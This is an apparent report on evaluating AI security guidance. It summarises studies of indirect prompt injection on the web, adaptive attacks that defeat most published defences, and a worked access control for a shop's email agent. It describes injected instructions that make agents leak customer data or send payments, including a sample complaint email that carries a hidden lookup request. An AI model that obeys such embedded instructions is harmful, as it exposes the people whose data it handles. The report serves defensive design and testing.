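Direct searches for attacks are more useful. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden instructions on real web pages because earlier research had demonstrated them in controlled settings. Google also searched for them in an archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month. The search covered static sites such as blogs and forums but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

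Most of the prompt injections Google found were crude. A summary on daily.dev lists pranks, simple experiments and attempts to manipulate search results, but also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A small number were attempts to make an AI system send out private data. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw no significant amount of advanced attacks and took this as a sign that attackers had not yet used researchers' published methods at scale.

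Later reports describe more purposeful attackers. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already reported a web page designed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements, the first such case it had observed. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

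A hidden instruction shows that somebody tried an attack, but not that an agent obeyed it or that anyone lost money. Researchers' demonstrations show that an attack can work, though attackers may never have used it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Someone writing guidance could fairly cite those results as proof of a weakness in real products, but not as four incidents.

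### Tests against adaptive attackers

A common way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed. The results can look impressive but mean very little. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

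Their automated attackers worked in a loop, trying an attack, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attempt. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed list of attacks to 96% with the new ones.

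The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, the defence's own confidence scores, which an outside attacker may never see, so a company should not expect nine in ten attacks on its own system to succeed. But a low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

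*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks from a program that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

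That is a strong result for a narrow task. The attacker was trying to extract secrets that the testers had placed in the model's instructions, and code can search a response for a known secret. Writing code that recognises every harmful email an agent might send would be much harder.

Researchers have therefore proposed controls that restrict an agent's actions so that it cannot do serious damage even if an attacker deceives the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), it was unknown whether such controls would withstand a strong attacker who knows the rules. The paper proposes a test that also measures how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks a person for approval and how much the monitoring slows it down. One experiment could then help practitioners weigh a control's security against its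 practical drawbacks.

"Adaptive" can describe very different tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows its attacker up to ten rounds against an agent that browses the web, far fewer than the hundreds in the test of the nine configurations. According to the paper, adaptive testing of defences for web agents is still limited in scope. A reader of any such result should check how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback it received and whether it knew the defence.

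Results also go out of date as attackers improve. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that their human participants together succeeded every time on a selected set of tests, while automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported that human testing might be reaching its limits, especially against Google's Gemini models. Their more capable automated attacker could still reliably deceive models that had looked robust on public tests.

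The attacker's goals in that experiment were random, harmless actions. The researchers chose them to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. A model might refuse more often if the hidden instruction asked for something obviously harmful, so the results don't directly show how often criminal attacks would succeed.

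Companies that run AI products face the same changing problem. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not something one can solve once and then stop working on. A recommendation that cites a test should therefore give the test's date, and somebody should repeat the test when the model or the available attacks change.

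### Three recommendations graded

The four questions give very different results for three common recommendations: storing model weights in a safe file format, using adversarial training, and filtering inputs for prompt injection.

| Evidence | Safe file format | Adversarial training | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | Strong | Some | Strong for crude attempts |
| Adaptive tests | Strong for the attack it blocks | Depends on the method | Strong evidence of weakness |
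| Deployed tests | Wide use, but that is not a test | None found up to 2023 | Mostly developers' reports |
| Cost | Partly known | High, varies with the method | Depends on false alarms |

The recommendation to use safetensors instead of pickle has the strongest support. A pickle file contains instructions that Python runs when it loads the model, and these can call almost any function on the computer. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have used this to steal passwords and gain remote control of machines. Almost all malicious models found on Hugging Face used pickle. Safetensors stores only the weights, so the file has no instructions to run, and independent auditors have examined the format.

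An attacker who knows that a company uses safetensors can't get past it with a cleverer file of the same kind, as they might with a scanner that looks for suspicious code, and has to find another route. Safetensors does not stop someone from training a backdoor into the weights. It also would not have helped in the attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, where the attackers published malicious software packages that installed cryptocurrency miners.

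How hard it is to switch depends on which models a company uses. A conversion tool exists, and *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that use of the format was growing. But in March 2025, 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files, and 21% contained only pickle files. The usual fallback is a restricted loader that permits only approved functions. Among 1,426 of the pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would reject. "Use safetensors where available" is therefore easy to defend, but a complete ban on pickle needs a plan for the exceptions.

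Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. A recommendation to use it is hard to grade because the term covers two quite different methods. In the simpler one, developers collect examples of attacks and add them to the training data. Nasr and colleagues tested three language-model defences of this type and broke all of them. The stronger method searches for new attacks throughout training, and aims to find

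min over θ of the average of [max over δ in D of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for the correct answer and δ for the attacker's change to the input. D is the set of changes the developers consider. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. The resulting protection has held up in tests on image models, but only against the kinds of change in D, and the tests don't cover other attacks.

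Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the search for each damaging change takes ten steps, a training update needs about eleven passes through the model instead of one. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of real evasion attacks, but the Belfast review found no test of any defence in a deployed system. Someone recommending adversarial training should at least name the method, the changes it covers and the kind of model it suits.

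An input filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks text for hidden instructions before the main model reads it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four such filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, developers described a prompt-injection filter that was easy to evade and a content filter that blocked harmless output.

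A filter may still be worth having, because most of the hidden instructions Google found on the web were crude. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters a useful but limited layer of defence. The main drawback is likely to be false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day, five of them malicious, and its filter catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 105 emails to find the five attacks, and many reviewers would soon stop looking carefully.

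The evidence supports using a filter to reduce the number of crude attacks, but not relying on one to let an agent make payments unsupervised. Readers given only the recommendation "filter inputs for prompt injection" could make that mistake.

### When guidance has to come before incidents

Lambros and Wilson argue that expert judgement should count for more than incident numbers when a threat is too new to have a record. If publishers waited for victims before giving advice, it would always come too late for somebody. Their experts ranked the poisoning of an agent's stored memory fourth among threats, but it ranked sixteenth in the incident records, which contained almost no cases of it.

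Public records are also slow and incomplete. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* cites research showing that disclosure through vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days, and companies have little reason to publicise attacks on their own systems. A lack of recorded incidents therefore means very little for a type of agent that went on sale last year. It means more for an attack that researchers described a decade ago on systems that companies have used widely ever since, if somebody would have noticed and reported it.

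The argument for acting early is strongest when the potential loss is large, the control is cheap and the damage would be hard to undo. Good examples are ETSI's requirement to document where public training data came from and limiting an agent's permissions. Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a stolen password or an ordinary mistake as well as from prompt injection, so the company benefits even if nobody attacks the agent through its emails. The argument is much weaker for adversarial training of a model that only a few employees can query, because the training is expensive and few people could carry out the attack.

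Urgency also doesn't justify leaving a defence untested. Researchers broke the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* without waiting for a criminal to attack them, and a publisher can commission the same kind of test before the first incident. The publisher can also measure false alarms and how much computing the defence needs. If there is no time for testing, the publisher can describe the threat and state that nobody has yet shown that the recommended defence works.

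## Checking whether an organisation can carry out a recommendation

A recommendation backed by good evidence can still fail because the organisation cannot carry it out. Limiting an AI agent's permissions, for example, is useful and inexpensive, but somebody has to know that the agent exists and be able to change what it can reach. The organisation also needs someone with the authority to order the change, someone who can work out which permissions the agent needs, a tool that enforces the limit, and a few free days before the launch. If any of these is missing, a manager may call the advice theoretical even though it is sound.

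The six preconditions are an inventory of AI systems, technical access to the model, a named owner, skills, tools and time. Checking them in that order makes sense because an organisation can't assign an owner to a system missing from its inventory, and there is little point in teaching staff to retrain a model that belongs to another company.

### An inventory of AI systems

Without a usable inventory, the security team tends to learn about AI systems from invoices or incidents. A quick test is to ask the security team and the purchasing department separately for a list of AI systems, then compare the lists.

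IANS, which sells research and advice to security teams, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs). *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026) reports that 60% kept a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audited their AI inventory. A register of approved tools omits those that employees use without approval, and only 29% of the CISOs regularly reviewed device or network logs for signs of AI use.

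Practitioners report the same problem. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) gives the full results of the SANS survey of security teams, sponsored by the security vendor Backslash. Its governance questions cover AI across the organisation, and 63% of practitioners complained that they could not see where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed, up from 56% in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 80% of leaders who told Rubrik that they had strong or complete oversight of their agents.

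A company without an inventory can start with one row for each system, recording what it does, who supplies the model, what data it can read and what it can do without a person's approval. Purchase records and login logs are better sources than a questionnaire, because employees may not know that a product they use contains AI. For an agent, the row should also record the credentials it uses. In *AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu (2026) treat these credentials as a separate class of asset that needs its own inventory. Only 21% of the CISOs in the IANS survey kept an inventory of the accounts and credentials that software uses.

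An organisation can use the list before it is complete. For example, a company that has found three agents able to make payments can limit their permissions while it looks for others.

### Technical access to the model

A customer of a hosted model cannot retrain it, inspect its training data or choose the file format of its weights. The customer therefore cannot carry out adversarial training, however good the evidence for it. This problem shows up when the person assigned the task searches the product's settings for an option that doesn't exist, or when someone writes "supplier's responsibility" in a compliance spreadsheet without asking the supplier.

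Many organisations seem to take their suppliers' management of AI risk on trust. In the SANS survey, 69% carried out AI-specific assessments of their suppliers, but 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. Since these figures total 116%, at least 16% must do both. Bromiley concludes that their assessments can only be form-filling. These organisations may instead question small suppliers closely and take large cloud providers on trust. Either way, they are unlikely to learn much about the models they depend on most.

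For each recommendation, the customer can decide whether to carry it out, raise it with the supplier or find a substitute. How the two should divide the work depends partly on their contract, but the customer can usually put a substitute in place itself. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for changing the larger system and the business process around a model, and for letting managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, an insurer that cannot make a hosted model resist doctored photographs can have a person inspect the car for any claim above £2,000, and then needs to know only how much it could lose on smaller claims.

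### A named owner

A good way to check whether a system has an owner is to ask who could switch it off tonight. The system has no owner if the answer is a committee or someone who has never heard of it.

In their AI Security Decisions survey, Zeltser and Yu also asked who was accountable for decisions about AI security. Zeltser reports that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable in fewer than half of the organisations. In about a quarter, nobody was clearly in charge of these decisions. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not settled who was accountable.

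Respondents whose organisations had not settled accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. That group has only about 40 people. A company that takes AI security seriously will also probably both appoint an owner and set up controls, so the appointment may not have caused the controls. Respondents also selected themselves. Zeltser explains in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* that anyone who secured AI could answer the ten questions through an open link and pass it on to a colleague. People who have given the subject no thought probably didn't respond, which suggests that the true share of organisations without an owner is higher.

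ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells AI training and credentials, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. In the poll, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 18% said the head of IT or technology, 13% said the CISO, and 20% did not know. These figures are compatible with Zeltser's, because a CISO can be accountable for how a company secures a system without being responsible for every harm the system causes.

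ISACA also found that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Some of them were presumably auditors or privacy staff in organisations where the operations team does know, so the figure does not measure how many organisations would struggle to halt one. But only 12% reported a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

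Naming an owner on paper may have little effect. The better evidence for this is a practitioner's description of the job: "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." The SANS survey is weaker evidence. In it, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, but the 57 leaders were a separate sample, not the practitioners' own bosses. Even if both groups were random samples, the margin of error on the 14-point gap would be about 14 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 28 points. Bromiley also infers that some leaders claimed both a formal programme and a policy still in its early stages, which 44% chose, but the published figures don't require any overlap because 50% and 44% add up to less than 100%.

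The owner therefore needs the authority to stop the system as well as a title. Once the company has named an owner for each important system, it can rehearse a shutdown and check whether the right people answer when called.

Chris Cochran of SANS recommends naming an owner before making the inventory of systems, then writing a one-page policy, briefing the team and reassessing after 90 days. That order works for the person who runs the whole programme, who can start without an inventory, but owners for individual systems can't be named until somebody has found the systems. Cochran says the sequence lifts most organisations one stage on the SANS maturity model within a quarter, but Cochran wrote that model and the SANS report gives no data for the claim.

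### Skills

A team that lacks the skills often cannot tell which attacks in a guidance document apply to its system. It may treat them all as equally urgent, or decide that the firewall deals with them.

A third of the leaders in the SANS survey named the skills gap as a top challenge. The CISOs in the other survey rated their security teams' effectiveness with AI at 4.9 out of 10, according to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 33% of organisations train all employees on AI, up from 22% in 2025. But that figure doesn't separate training in securing AI from training in using it productively, which doesn't teach employees to secure it.

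Few companies can hire someone who understands both machine learning and security, but most larger ones already employ people who understand one or the other. They can put one of each in a room with a diagram of a single system. The engineer explains where the data comes from and where the outputs go, and the security analyst marks every point where an outsider could read or write data. Together they can work out which attacks an outsider has enough access to carry out. The exercise also shows which skill is missing, such as testing an agent, so the company can find one person with that skill instead of sending twenty people on a general course.

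### Tools

A control exists only in written policy if the organisation lacks the tools to carry it out. For example, an organisation's policy may include the sentence "We monitor prompts for signs of attack" when nobody can produce last week's log.

In the IANS survey, 31% of organisations logged and monitored prompts, 19% had defences against prompt injection and 15% filtered the model's output. A lack of logging is more serious than a lack of filters. Attackers who adapt to filters get past most of them, but a company with no record of what its agent read and did cannot investigate an incident, even if it has other protections.

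The AI Security Decisions survey found that companies most often rely on the general-purpose security tools they already have, followed by features that AI and cloud providers build into their services, and then controls built in-house. Zeltser advises companies to check what their existing tools cover before buying anything, which is sensible if they check each kind of asset separately.

Dedicated controls were least common for the assets that make agents work: the software that connects the model to tools and data, the agent's credentials, and the content the agent works from. The last two were also the assets that worried respondents most. A dedicated control is one that the organisation set up specifically for that asset. A company whose ordinary login system also issues short-lived credentials to agents might have answered that it has no dedicated control, even though its agents' credentials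 are well protected.

AI-generated code shows why the wording matters. Respondents reported having it more often than any other asset, and fewer than half of those who had it protected it with a dedicated control, yet almost nobody named it as a main worry. They may reasonably have thought that a scanner for human-written code also works on AI-generated code. That reasoning doesn't apply to the content an agent reads, because a network firewall cannot detect that a sentence in an email is an instruction to the agent. A company looking for gaps in its existing tools should therefore check first how it protects the content its agents read.

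### Time

A team that is short of time can easily seem uninterested in security. It may leave a security task in the backlog through several releases or schedule the security test for the month after launch. Sometimes a manager grants an exception with no end date.

In the IANS survey, 71% of organisations had not carried out adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said that it was not currently a priority. If both percentages refer to all 113 organisations, about half of those that had not tested had decided not to for now. Likely reasons why the others had not tested include a lack of time and a lack of people who know how.

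Deadlines usually take priority because somebody outside the security team enforces them. In the SANS survey, 43% of practitioners named internal risk management as the main driver of AI governance, and 24% named regulation. Bromiley points out that a company can postpone work it has set itself more easily than work a regulator demands.

The best remedy is often to release the product with fewer powers. An assistant that can read a calendar but not send invitations needs much less testing than one that can do both, and the team can add invitations once it has tested them. This gives the product manager a reason to want the test done. Adrian Sanabria, who advises clients for IANS, recommends automating attack tests so that they run at every deployment, as ordinary software tests do. Setting this up takes a lot of custom work, so a team launching in two weeks should probably test its riskiest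 function by hand and automate later.

### What earlier studies found

Researchers reported most of these shortages before the bulk of today's guidance existed. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government.

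Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by adding the three government bodies that had not given a usable answer. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, whose main concerns were phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic", an early version of the complaint that the advice is theoretical.

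Access was already a problem too. Ten organisations used machine learning as a hosted service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow had already withstood attacks of this kind. The study left out start-ups and favoured organisations with a strong interest in security, so the shortages were probably worse elsewhere.

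In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues scored practitioners' awareness of attacks on models, privacy and ordinary security, and found it low overall. Later papers report different numbers of participants for the study. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives 83, and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives 72.

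A low score shows that people are missing something but doesn't show how they reason. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues therefore asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw one of their projects and mark where an attacker might strike (*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, 2022). They had also approached two multinationals, which refused after internal risk assessments.

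The participants knew machine learning well, but when discussing attacks on the model they often drifted to ordinary security attacks. One said that an attacker trying to trick the model with altered inputs, known as evasion, would need to know which keys the company used. Someone who confuses the two kinds of attack could read a clear recommendation about evasion and conclude that their password policy already covers it. Four of the 15 participants thought the threat was somebody else's responsibility, and seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability.

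Some of the companies were also better protected than they realised. Eight participants mentioned a practice that makes attacks on a model harder, but several had adopted it for reasons other than security, such as improving accuracy by retraining on uncertain cases. Asking engineers what they already do can therefore save work. The drawings also help with inventories, because six participants described projects with several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and a list with one row per product would miss some of the models.

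The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues tested which organisations have more safeguards. They recruited 139 practitioners through their own contacts and online communities, and did not pay them. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% of security, but only 17.3% reported knowledge of machine learning, security and attacks on machine learning. The number of safeguards an organisation had, from none to seven, rose with its experience of running AI, with past attacks and with the risk it expected. Company size made no significant difference.

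That last result is encouraging for small firms, but counting safeguards such as documentation and incident response doesn't show how good they were. A sample of 139 could also miss a modest effect of firm size.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers to examine why defences are lacking. Lack of knowledge, which most researchers had blamed, was one barrier, since employers gave people little reason to learn about attacks and few resources for doing so. Participants also could not assess how much risk their own systems faced, and their companies' structures and goals favoured other work. Training would help with the first barrier and perhaps the second, but it would not help an engineer whose manager rewards only accuracy and speed.

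In February 2026, Kakkad and colleagues returned to these questions with a survey of 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited at a conference in 2023. People with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035). A background in machine learning made no significant difference. However, the researchers ran six such tests, and neither security result meets the usual corrected threshold of about 0.008 (0.05 ÷ 6). The pattern fits the earlier studies, but a survey of 12 people adds very little evidence.

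The same paper describes a possible way to teach the missing skills. Fifteen students tried two hacking exercises. In one, they fed bad training data to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a product. Afterwards, the students had a higher opinion of such exercises as a way to learn about machine learning, but the researchers did not measure whether they could now protect a chatbot.

### Immature guidance or immature organisations

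When practitioners call guidance theoretical, the guidance may be immature, or their organisations may not be mature enough to carry it out. Publishers will be tempted to blame the organisations, and practitioners to blame the guidance.

Several of the 2026 results show weaknesses in the organisations themselves. Keeping a list of systems, checking it and putting someone in charge are ordinary management tasks that need no research on AI. Only 14% of the CISOs in the IANS survey included accounts and credentials used by software in their access reviews, although companies had such accounts long before they had AI agents. Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey also found large differences among organisations that could all read the same public advice.

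Other results are harder to blame on the organisations. Practitioners who responded to the UK consultation had read the draft Code and still asked for more detail on how to implement it. In the SANS survey, 54% said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, almost the same share as in 2025. Organisations could already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 by then, so some of these respondents may not have known about the standard. Others may have thought it too general to count, and the survey does not distinguish between the two groups.

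In the IANS survey, 61% of organisations aligned with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and 71% had not tested their AI systems, so at least 32% had aligned with the framework without testing their systems. These organisations may have adopted the framework for appearances, or they may have followed it in good faith without finding out how to test an agent, since the framework deliberately leaves such methods to the reader.

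*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CISOs whose AI security programmes were immature put their present risk from AI at 7.8 out of 10 on average, while those with more mature programmes put it at 3.7. These figures are inconclusive. The CISOs were rating their own organisations, and a programme may have matured because the guidance was good or because the company had money to spend.

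The 2020 and 2026 studies are also hard to compare because they asked different people different questions, and many companies have meanwhile moved from image classifiers to agents, which are harder to secure. If a lack of guidance had been the main obstacle, six years of publishing should have removed much of it, but these differences make that hard to test.

The two explanations do predict different things, so somebody could test them with one recommendation and a few dozen organisations:

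| What to observe | If the guidance is the problem | If the organisations are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that meet all six preconditions try the recommendation | Many get stuck, often at the same step | Most succeed |
| How organisations that fail handle ordinary security | They list their software and review access properly | They have the same gaps there |
| Some get a more detailed guide but no extra staff time | They make progress | Little changes |
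| Others get staff time but no new guide | Little changes | They make progress |

The answer will probably differ between recommendations. A company that has never listed its AI systems is unlikely to need a longer document about inventories. A well-staffed team that cannot tell how thoroughly to test an agent has a fair complaint about the guidance.

A third possibility is that well-prepared organisations may get stuck because the recommended defence doesn't work, as can happen with prompt-injection filters. In the table's first row, this would look like a fault in the guidance. Before rewriting a recommendation that capable teams cannot carry out, a publisher should therefore check whether anyone has managed it.

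## Turning a principle into a control that can be tested

A team may have the skills, tools and time to follow a recommendation and still not know what to configure. For example, an online furniture shop might have an agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies. The shop built the agent on a hosted model, so it is the agent's developer and system operator but cannot change the model. It receives about 400 messages a day and holds 40,000 customer records.

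The threat model assumes an attacker who can send the agent any number of emails, can read the replies, and wants other customers' data. The attacker needs no account or password. For example, they could email a complaint about a wobbly table that ends with an instruction to look up another customer's orders and include them in the reply.

Most guidance would recommend that the shop limit the agent's permissions and treat incoming text as untrusted. Both are good advice, but neither specifies which settings to change in which product.

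### What the published texts settle

Provision 2.2 of the UK Code, like the matching one in ETSI's EN 304 223, requires AI systems to withstand attacks but does not specify a method. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned to help readers apply the Code, gives example measures for each provision in four cases: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own language model, and a small organisation working with an openly available one. For the chatbot, which is the closest to the shop's agent, the guide recommends meeting provision 2.2 with threat modelling, controls for the risks on OWASP's list, and input validation to prevent prompt injection.

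Input validation works well when the input has a fixed format. If order numbers contain only digits, a program can reject one that contains letters. A customer's email has no fixed format, and "Please send the details to my new address" could be an honest request or an attack. A shop that followed the example literally would probably build a filter that attackers can evade.

In the same row of the guide, Sotiropoulos more usefully advises documenting each control at the design stage and linking it to test cases that check whether it works. The shop has to write the test cases itself. The guide deliberately leaves how to verify conformity to standards bodies and the assurance industry.

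The guide is more specific about records, and an engineer could start work from its description. Provision 2.3 requires an audit trail. For a chatbot, Sotiropoulos recommends keeping every version of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and logging the search terms and document identifiers whenever the system retrieves data. Critical systems with compliance requirements should write their logs to storage that nobody can overwrite.

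On permissions, EN 304 223 leaves the shop to work out which ones an email agent's function requires.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* comes closest to the shop's problem. It traces harmful actions by AI systems to three causes: functions the system doesn't need, permissions it doesn't need, and too much freedom to act without approval. One example is an assistant that summarises a person's email using a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it.

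OWASP gives three ways to prevent this: use a plug-in that can only read mail, log in with read-only access, or have the user press "send" on every message. The furniture shop can't use the first two because its agent has to send replies. Under the third, staff would have to approve 400 messages a day, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

The more general advice in the entry fits better. OWASP recommends that lookups run with the rights of the user they serve, and that the systems receiving the agent's requests decide what to allow instead of leaving that to the model. It also separates measures that prevent harmful actions from logging and rate limits, which only reduce the damage, but it gives no test or pass mark for any of this advice.

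The risk has since moved from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The new edition arranges its measures for another risk, sensitive information disclosure, in tiers so that organisations can introduce them gradually. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advised assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

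NIST's SP 800-53 already contains a control on least privilege (AC-6), which applies to both users and programs acting for them. NIST's planned overlay for single agents could explain how to apply AC-6 to an email agent, but the overlay is still only a proposal.

| Text | What it settles | What the shop must decide |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code and Sotiropoulos's guide | The agent must withstand attacks; each control needs a test case; the shop must keep an audit trail | Which attacks, how much resistance and what to test |
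| EN 304 223 | The agent gets only the permissions its function needs | Which permissions those are |
| OWASP's entry | Other systems, not the model, should authorise each action | How to limit an agent that has to send mail, and how to test the limit |
| SP 800-53 and the planned NIST overlay | Least privilege applies to programs too | Everything specific to agents, until the overlay exists |

The texts recommend the same direction, and together they supply about half of what a control needs. The organization still has to choose the setting, the test and the pass mark.

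### The control in full

An obvious setting, "Reply only to the sender", would not stop the attack in the threat model, because the attacker is the sender. The attacker could write from a new address, persuade the agent to look up Mrs Patel's orders, and receive them without breaking the rule.

The shop needs two limits that work together. The agent may write only to the address in a customer's record, and it may open only that customer's record. Software outside the model can enforce both:

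1. A message arrives at the mail gateway, an ordinary program that handles all the agent's mail. The gateway looks for the sender's address in the customer file.
2. If it finds a match, it gives the agent a temporary key that opens that customer's record and no other.
3. The agent reads the message, looks up the record and writes the text of a reply.
4. The gateway takes the recipient's address from the customer record, sends the reply and cancels the key. The agent never supplies an address.
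5. If the sender's address isn't on file, the agent gets no key, and its draft goes to a member of staff.

If an attacker forges Mrs Patel's address on an incoming email, the reply still goes to her. She receives a puzzling message about her own order, but nothing leaks. The key must not let the agent edit the record, because a hidden instruction could otherwise make it change the address on file before replying. The agent must also start afresh with each message, or it might carry one customer's details into a reply to another.

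The written control could then look like this. The numbers are examples, and another company would choose its own.

| Part | Text of the control |
|---|---|
| Scope | The customer-service email agent, its mail gateway and its record lookup. Staff mailboxes are excluded. |
| Owner | The customer-service systems manager, who can suspend the agent at any hour without asking for approval. A named deputy covers absences. |
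| Setting | One reply per incoming message, only to the address on file, with no copies. One read-only record per message. No memory between messages. Drafts to unknown senders go to staff. |
| Test | A tester uses the agent's credentials to make 40 forbidden requests directly to the gateway and the lookup, then sends 50 ordinary customer messages through the whole system. |
| Pass mark | The software refuses and logs all 40 forbidden requests. All 50 ordinary replies reach the right customer. Any failure blocks the release. |
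| Log evidence | For each message: its identifier, the model and prompt versions, the record requested, the record opened, the recipient and any refusal. The agent's account cannot alter the log. |
| Review | Before any change to the model, prompt, tools, gateway or customer file. Within one working day of a misdirected reply, or of more than five refusals in a day. Otherwise every six months. |

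The tester makes the forbidden requests directly to the gateway because a test using hostile emails would also depend on whether the model followed the hidden instructions. If the model ignored them all, the gateway would never receive a forbidden request, and the tester wouldn't learn whether it would refuse one. Bypassing the model simulates an attacker who has taken complete control of it.

The 40 requests should all differ. Some could add a second recipient or a hidden copy, and others could use an address that differs by one character, an expired key or another customer's record number. Ordinary software normally gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating one request 40 times would reveal less than sending 40 different ones. The 50 ordinary messages test whether the gateway lets legitimate messages through, since a gateway that refused everything would pass the security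 test.

The review row depends on the shop hearing about changes, including those its supplier makes. Sotiropoulos recommends alerts for changes to the fraud detector's external components. The shop needs similar alerts for its hosted model, or a fixed model version that the supplier changes only after giving notice. The guide uses "regularly" for anything from continuous to annual checks, depending on the risk, so the shop chose the six-month interval itself.

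The control also takes staff time. If a tenth of the 400 daily messages come from addresses not on file, staff have to check 40 drafts a day, which takes two hours at three minutes each. The shop might reduce this by asking customers to send queries from their online accounts, or it might decide that protecting 40,000 records is worth two hours a day.

It may also find that it needs a simpler system than the agent it had in mind. Sotiropoulos suggests checking whether a simpler algorithm could do a chatbot's job. A program that sends order updates from a template has no instructions for an attacker to override.

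### Why a filter needs a different kind of test

Suppose the shop skips these limits. It lets the agent open any record and write to any address, and buys a filter that searches incoming email for hidden instructions. A tester sends 300 injections, and none makes the agent send out another customer's data.

That sounds like a perfect result, but it is compatible with a success rate of about 1%. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^300. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

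p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. If the shop receives 20 hostile messages a day, a 1% rate would mean 73 leaks a year, even though the filter passed every test. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 tests can't show that.

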